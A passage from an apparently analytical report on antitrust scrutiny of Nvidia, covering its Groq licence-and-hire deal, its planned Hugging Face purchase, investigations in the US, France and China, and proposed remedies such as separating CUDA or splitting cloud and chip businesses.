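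The plan did not go ahead on that scale. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round, and OpenAI agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from it. OpenAI's later plan to buy TPUs suggests that Nvidia's investment did not secure exclusivity, but it does not show how Nvidia treats OpenAI's smaller competitors.

### Groq

Groq designed chips only for inference, the part of the market where the two senators thought Nvidia faced more competition. On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia. Ross moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other employees, while Groq stayed in business as a separate company. A deal in which a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders is called a licence-and-hire deal or reverse acqui-hire.

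Groq's announcement did not give a price. The senators used CNBC's figure of $20 billion, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives $17 billion in a summary of a later New York Times report. Either sum is very large for a licence that other companies can also buy.

In February 2026 Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate this deal, Meta's deal with Scale AI and Google's deal with Windsurf. They called the three deals "de facto mergers" and wanted the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said in January that the agency would look into such deals.

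In their March letter to Nvidia, the senators wrote that without its engineers, Groq would fall behind and its technology would be worth less to any other company that licensed it. Their evidence that Groq's chips were better comes from Groq's website and one of its investors, so it deserves somewhat less weight. Their evidence of harm to customers is stronger. Reuters reported that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference work and that the Nvidia deal ended the talks. OpenAI, a major buyer, lost one of its few alternatives to Nvidia, though it still had others and in January signed a large contract with Cerebras, another maker of specialised chips.

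The letter is less consistent about what Nvidia acquired. In places it says Nvidia is acquiring "all of Groq's assets", but it also acknowledges that the licence is non-exclusive and asks whether Groq will keep licensing its designs to others. The answer matters because the deal looks less like a merger if other companies can license and use the designs.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department opened an inquiry shortly after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Companies must report large mergers to the government before completing them, and the department wants to know whether Nvidia chose a licence to avoid this requirement. Nvidia had some reason to avoid it, because the FTC sued in December 2021 to stop the company from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia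 gave up two months later.

The senators point to a federal rule that requires officials to ignore any device meant to avoid the filing requirement and to judge a deal by its substance. Stanciuc thinks a case would still be hard to prove, because the test in merger law is generally whether control has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs, but that describes the deal's result and does not address the department's questions about its structure.

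Even a win for the government might change little. Stanciuc thinks a fine is possible but an order to unwind the deal is unlikely. The maximum penalty for skipping a required merger filing is about $53,000 a day. Penalties at that rate from the announcement to the news of the inquiry in September 2026 would total roughly $14 million, less than a thousandth of what Nvidia paid.

### Hugging Face

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face outright, so the authorities can review the deal before it closes. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the price at $12,930,300,000. More than 18 million people use the platform, which holds over 3 million models. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of accelerator, and that users would not need Nvidia's chips.

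The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Huang's promise rules out a platform that works only with Nvidia, but the company could still use the platform against competitors in subtler ways. It could make its own chips the default choice when a developer deploys a model, or fix problems on AMD's chips more slowly. It might also see early which models and rival accelerators were becoming popular.

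That power is limited because anyone can copy the models to another site, so a platform that treated AMD's users badly would risk losing them. Moving 18 million people would be harder, though, and developers tend to publish where others will look. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It also has a stake in Reflection AI, which develops open models, and has held talks with the company about a takeover or a larger investment.

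### The state of the investigations

Only China has announced a finding against Nvidia, and it is preliminary. Most public information about the American inquiries comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

| Inquiry | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department, conduct | Nvidia's deals and stakes in other companies, how it sells chips, and possible pressure on buyers | Open in October 2026, no public complaint |
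| US Justice Department, Groq | Whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid a merger review | Request for information sent, as reported in September 2026 |
| US Justice Department, Hugging Face | Control over the distribution of AI models | Officials asking questions in October 2026 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in the market for AI chips | Nearly complete in July 2026, no date for a decision |
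| China's market regulator | Conditions on the purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 |

The American investigation of Nvidia's conduct began under President Biden and has continued under a new administration. On 12 November 2026 two officials told the news site Semafor about an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026). This was probably the same investigation. The officials also mentioned separate investigations of Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer.

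Those investigations are part of a dispute over exports to China, which is easy to confuse with the antitrust case because the Justice Department is involved in both. The July 2024 letter also accused Nvidia of getting around American export restrictions through resellers, shell companies and cloud services. In December 2026, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* reported that the department had demanded evidence from Nvidia. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also demanding documents about Nvidia's sales, according to CBS News' *California attorney general says he'll pursue Nvidia probe*.

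A subpoena does not mean that the company is a suspect. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said there was no evidence of criminal wrongdoing and that the department was investigating companies to which Nvidia had sold, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Blanche says Nvidia, Huang, broke no laws*. In November Blanche had called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen" in reply to questions about a controversy involving Huang, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Attorney General Blanche sidesteps questions about DOJ probe into Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Neither remark settles the accusations about competition.

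In France, investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a case on the company itself. A 2024 study by the French competition authority warned that the industry depended on CUDA. Umberto Berkani, who leads the authority's investigations, said in July 2026 that the work was nearly finished (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The authority could then bring formal charges, which Nvidia could contest, or close the case.

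China's case goes back to 2020, when its regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not force them to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had broken those conditions and China's antimonopoly law, and that the investigation would continue. The regulator did not explain what Nvidia had done. By then American export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia may have been unable to avoid the violation without breaking American law. The announcement also came during trade talks between the United States and China. That November the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies.

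## What structural remedies do the critics propose, and would they work?

If one of these investigations ends in a finding against Nvidia, a court or regulator will have to decide what should change. In their 2023 guide, Vipra and Myers West made seven antitrust proposals covering the whole supply chain. Some would transform Nvidia's business, while others would mainly affect Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which design some of the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

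### AI Now's seven proposals

| Proposal | Effect on Nvidia | Effect on the big cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud services from chip design | It could no longer rent out its own chips | They would have to give up their chip teams |
| Separate chips from their software, or require interoperability | It would lose CUDA or have to open it to rivals | The rule could also cover the software for their own chips |
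| Separate AI models from cloud services | Small | They would have to choose between their models and their clouds |
| Nondiscrimination duties | It would have to supply customers on equal terms | They would have to rent out compute on equal terms |
| Early merger enforcement | Closer scrutiny of its purchases | Closer scrutiny of theirs |
| Action against bundling and restrictive licences | Limits on selling chips and software as a package | Limits on their own packages |
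| Marketplace rules | None in 2023 | Fair treatment for developers who sell through them |

CUDA is the guide's main example of why chips and software should be separate. Vipra and Myers West would stop cloud providers from designing chips because a customer who writes software for a cloud's own chip may find it hard to leave that cloud. They would stop the same providers from developing AI models partly for safety, since it would then be clearer which company is responsible for a model's behaviour.

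The marketplace rules were a response to Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to its own models alongside those of developers such as Anthropic. Such rules could also apply to Nvidia if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through.

A nondiscrimination duty is hard to write for a product in short supply. Nvidia could fill orders by date, which favours customers with cash ready, or in proportion to order size, which rewards customers who order more than they need. Either rule would end the early access that Nvidia gives to smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, so a duty meant to protect small customers could help the largest ones. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, regulators would also struggle to define "fair" and "reasonable" terms in an industry that spends so much on research.

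Merger enforcement is easier to extend. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had in effect merged with the AI company Inflection by hiring its key staff and licensing its technology, though it then cleared the deal. Other authorities could review licence-and-hire deals like Nvidia's with Groq in the same way.

AI Now later suggested more remedies in a policy toolkit on data centres, *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. It suggests that big technology companies might have to sell their cloud businesses altogether, and that private-equity firms might have to stay out of the electricity industry. It also suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

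That ban would have stopped Nvidia from putting $30 billion into OpenAI. It would also cover Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, because all three companies design chips. But it probably wouldn't cover Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing and don't mainly develop AI. The AI developers would have to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere.

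### Taking CUDA away from Nvidia

Vipra and Myers West discuss separating CUDA from Nvidia in one short paragraph and don't say who would own it. The choice of owner matters a great deal because developers can download CUDA for free and Nvidia pays CUDA's engineers out of chip sales.

An independent CUDA company would need another source of income. It could charge developers, who would resent it, or chip makers. If it charged chip makers, Nvidia would be by far its largest customer, and the company would have good reason to tune its software for Nvidia's chips first. A non-profit foundation might be more neutral. Meta handed PyTorch to one in 2022, with AMD, Google and Nvidia among the founding members. But PyTorch is less closely tied to the hardware. CUDA's engineers need to know how a chip works long before it goes on sale, so Nvidia would have to share unreleased designs with an organisation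 that also served AMD. The order would also have to stop Nvidia from writing a replacement.

If CUDA supported AMD's GPUs, AMD would gain most with customers whose engineers have written a lot of code directly for CUDA, because that code could run without a rewrite. It wouldn't necessarily run fast, so AMD would still have to pay for years of tuning.

Under an interoperability order, Nvidia would keep CUDA and continue to pay for it, but would have to document how CUDA programs communicate with its chips and let rivals build software that runs the same programs on other chips. A modest order could start by removing the licence clause that forbids users to reverse-engineer the code CUDA produces in order to translate it for other companies' chips. This would require no engineering work from Nvidia and no new owner for CUDA, which makes it a better first step than a break-up.

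A fuller order would need close supervision. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to connect to Windows, and it later fined the company twice, in 2006 and 2008, for not complying properly. China imposed similar requirements on Nvidia when it approved the Mellanox purchase in 2020. Besides supplying its products fairly, Nvidia had to keep them interoperable with other companies' products, protect those companies' confidential information, and keep its GPU and networking teams apart. China's regulator says that Nvidia broke the conditions but hasn't said how, so outsiders can't learn much from the case.

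The OECD, by contrast, worries that early standards can entrench the company whose system becomes the standard. If every chip maker built hardware to run CUDA programs, Nvidia would still decide how CUDA developed. The OECD suggests public support for open-source alternatives instead. That is less risky but probably slower, since AMD's software is largely open source and has not displaced CUDA.

Nvidia's best technical defence is that designing its chips and software together makes both better. American courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In the 1970s IBM faced a claim that it had illegally tied memory to its processors, and the court sided with IBM because the integrated product was technically superior.

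In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025), an analyst at Georgetown University, describes a contrary precedent, a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. AT&T kept its laboratory, so its designers continued to work together. Follow-on innovation in other industries rose by 15%, but the economists who measured that increase found none in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. AMD is in the same market as Nvidia, so opening CUDA might do little for AMD unless regulators also dealt with any exclusionary conduct.

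Unbundling can also fail because customers like the bundle. The 2004 decision required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, and hardly anyone bought it.

### Do Google, Amazon and AMD already do the job?

Many opponents of a break-up would say that the market is already reducing concentration on its own. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whose work the OECD cites, argue that every large company with a strong position in one layer of AI wants the other layers to be cheap and interchangeable. Amazon designs chips because cheaper chips help it sell more cloud services, and Nvidia supports new cloud providers because cheaper cloud services help it sell more chips. They think at least seven large companies may end up competing in several layers, far more than in most digital markets.

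Open Markets answered a version of this argument in February 2026 with *Google, Amazon, and Microsoft Use Proprietary AI Chips to Strengthen Cloud Monopolies*. FitzGerald (2026) pointed out that customers could rent Google's TPUs but not buy them, so a start-up that left Nvidia for TPUs would depend on Google for both its chips and its cloud. British regulators had found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year, and a chip available in only one cloud would make switching even harder. FitzGerald saw little reason to expect cloud companies to offer their chips to potential competitors.

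Google was already making its TPUs more widely available. Its parent, Alphabet, first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres between April and June (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). In May Google announced a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, which is due to bring 500 megawatts of capacity into use in 2027. By July Google was courting cloud providers that Nvidia had backed, according to *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026).

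The deal with Oracle in October went furthest, because Oracle competes with Google in the cloud. *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Oracle also plans to offer Cerebras accelerators and OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño. Customers could then choose between several kinds of chip without leaving Oracle.

Moving code to a TPU is also getting easier. Two widely used programs for running AI models used to need JAX, Google's own framework, to work on TPUs. New versions work directly with PyTorch, mostly without rewriting code, and Meta already uses one of them to serve AI on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. This mainly helps with inference. A company that trains large models on thousands of chips would still have to change much more.

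FitzGerald was therefore wrong about what Google would do, but the sales are still small. Oracle won't start installing TPUs until 2027, and the companies have not disclosed prices or quantities. Alphabet also expects most of the revenue from its first supply agreements to come in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company's first priority was keeping the chips it needs for its own leading models. AI developers that use TPUs therefore depend on a competitor with first claim on the supply.

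Google, like Nvidia, sells its chips as part of a larger system. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described a TPU system as one product that combines hardware, compilers, other software and optical networking. Open Markets and its allies object when Nvidia sells such a package, but a general rule against bundling would also have to cover Google's.

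FitzGerald's argument fits Amazon better. Amazon designed Trainium for its own cloud and has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which is committed to using the chip. But FitzGerald describes buyers as choosing between Nvidia's prices and a cloud provider's proprietary chip, which leaves out AMD, whose GPUs anyone can buy and put in any data centre. However, AMD shipped only about a thirteenth as much computing capacity as Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025.

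Nvidia has real rivals, but they have not yet made it cut its prices much. Its gross margin in the October quarter was higher than a year earlier. The supply agreements due in 2027 will be a better test, because by then some large buyers should be able to threaten to take their orders elsewhere.

### A break-up that could help Nvidia

Separating cloud services from chip design would affect Nvidia far less than its competitors. Nvidia would have to leave the cloud market, which is a small part of its business, while Google and Amazon would have to sell or spin off the teams that design their TPU and Trainium chips. Google and Amazon accounted for 77% of the computing capacity that the four big makers other than Nvidia shipped at the end of 2025, and AMD and Huawei accounted for the rest.

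An independent TPU company might well compete harder. It would have no models of its own to put first, so it could sell to whoever paid most. Microsoft and Amazon might buy from it more readily, since the money would no longer go to a rival cloud.

It would also lose Google, the customer that made TPUs possible. Google has used them since 2015 and could pay for each new generation knowing that its own products would need the chips. Vipra and Myers West cite figures from before the AI boom in which chip design costs were rising by 24% a year and the semiconductor market by 7%. At those rates, design costs nearly triple in five years while the market grows by 40%. A new company would have to cover such costs and reserve factory space years ahead, against a competitor with $390 billion in supply commitments. Groq, an independent chip designer, ended up in a licence-and-hire deal with Nvidia.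 Cerebras is doing better, with OpenAI and now Oracle as customers.

A long supply contract could ease the separation. When AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries in 2009, it agreed to keep buying from them. This guaranteed the new company a customer, but AMD later had to pay hundreds of millions of dollars to get out of purchases it no longer wanted. A similar contract between Google and a TPU company would keep the chips funded, but it would also preserve much of the tie that the separation was supposed to end.

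The timing makes the proposal even riskier, because companies now planning data centres for 2028 would hesitate to buy from a business in the middle of a forced sale, and many would choose Nvidia instead. Google has already begun selling TPUs without being forced to, so it makes more sense to see how far those sales go. If Google held back chips from competitors, a duty to supply them would address the problem more directly than a break-up.

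### Courts, China and TSMC

An American court could order a break-up only after finding that Nvidia had broken the law. *The DOJ and Nvidia*, a Biden-era analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns against targeting a company for its size. But it accepts that the Justice Department should sue if Nvidia uses a monopoly in chips to force other products on customers.

Even a ruling that a company broke antitrust law may not lead to a breakup. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft, and in September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Cases are also slow. The European Commission fined Intel in 2009 over rebates that it thought had shut out AMD, and Intel won on that point in 2024.

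AI Now proposes writing rules in advance. Congress could impose a separation without proving misconduct, although Corrigan notes that none of the recent bills against self-preferencing by technology companies has become law. Some countries also let competition authorities change a market without finding that a company has broken the law. Britain used such a power in 2009 to make the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. But a British order to restructure an American chip designer would be much harder to enforce, and the OECD thinks authorities may first need stronger evidence that ordinary enforcement is too slow.

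The American Action Forum also fears that weakening Nvidia could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Corrigan replies that protected companies grow complacent, and that an industry in which everyone builds the same thing is easier to surprise, as DeepSeek showed. Both arguments are about the whole AI industry, and the effect on chips would depend on the remedy. If customers moved from Nvidia to AMD or Google, the business would stay with American companies. Opening CUDA to every chip maker would be riskier, because Huawei could use it too. A court could limit the licence to certain companies, but once Nvidia published the technical details, it would be hard to keep them from anyone.

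None of the seven proposals would produce more chips in the short run. When Vipra and Myers West wrote their guide, TSMC made the best chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and they recognised that it would be an obstacle for any new competitor. The cost of a new factory had risen from about $7 billion in 2017 to more than $20 billion. If TSMC is at full capacity, making an extra chip for AMD means making one fewer for Nvidia. Shifting production to AMD could still improve prices and terms for buyers, but it wouldn't end the shortage. A nondiscrimination duty on TSMC might help new chip designers more than anything done to Nvidia, but Taiwan would be the obvious government to impose it, and Taiwan has little reason to restrict its most important company.

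Some people see an advantage in having so few suppliers. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed that the United States allow sales of AI chips only to buyers who could show they would use them safely and ethically. Such a rule is easier to enforce on one seller than on ten. But it doesn't require a monopoly, since American export controls already cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. Breaking up Nvidia would also leave TSMC and ASML in place, and governments could still use them to control who gets the most advanced chips.
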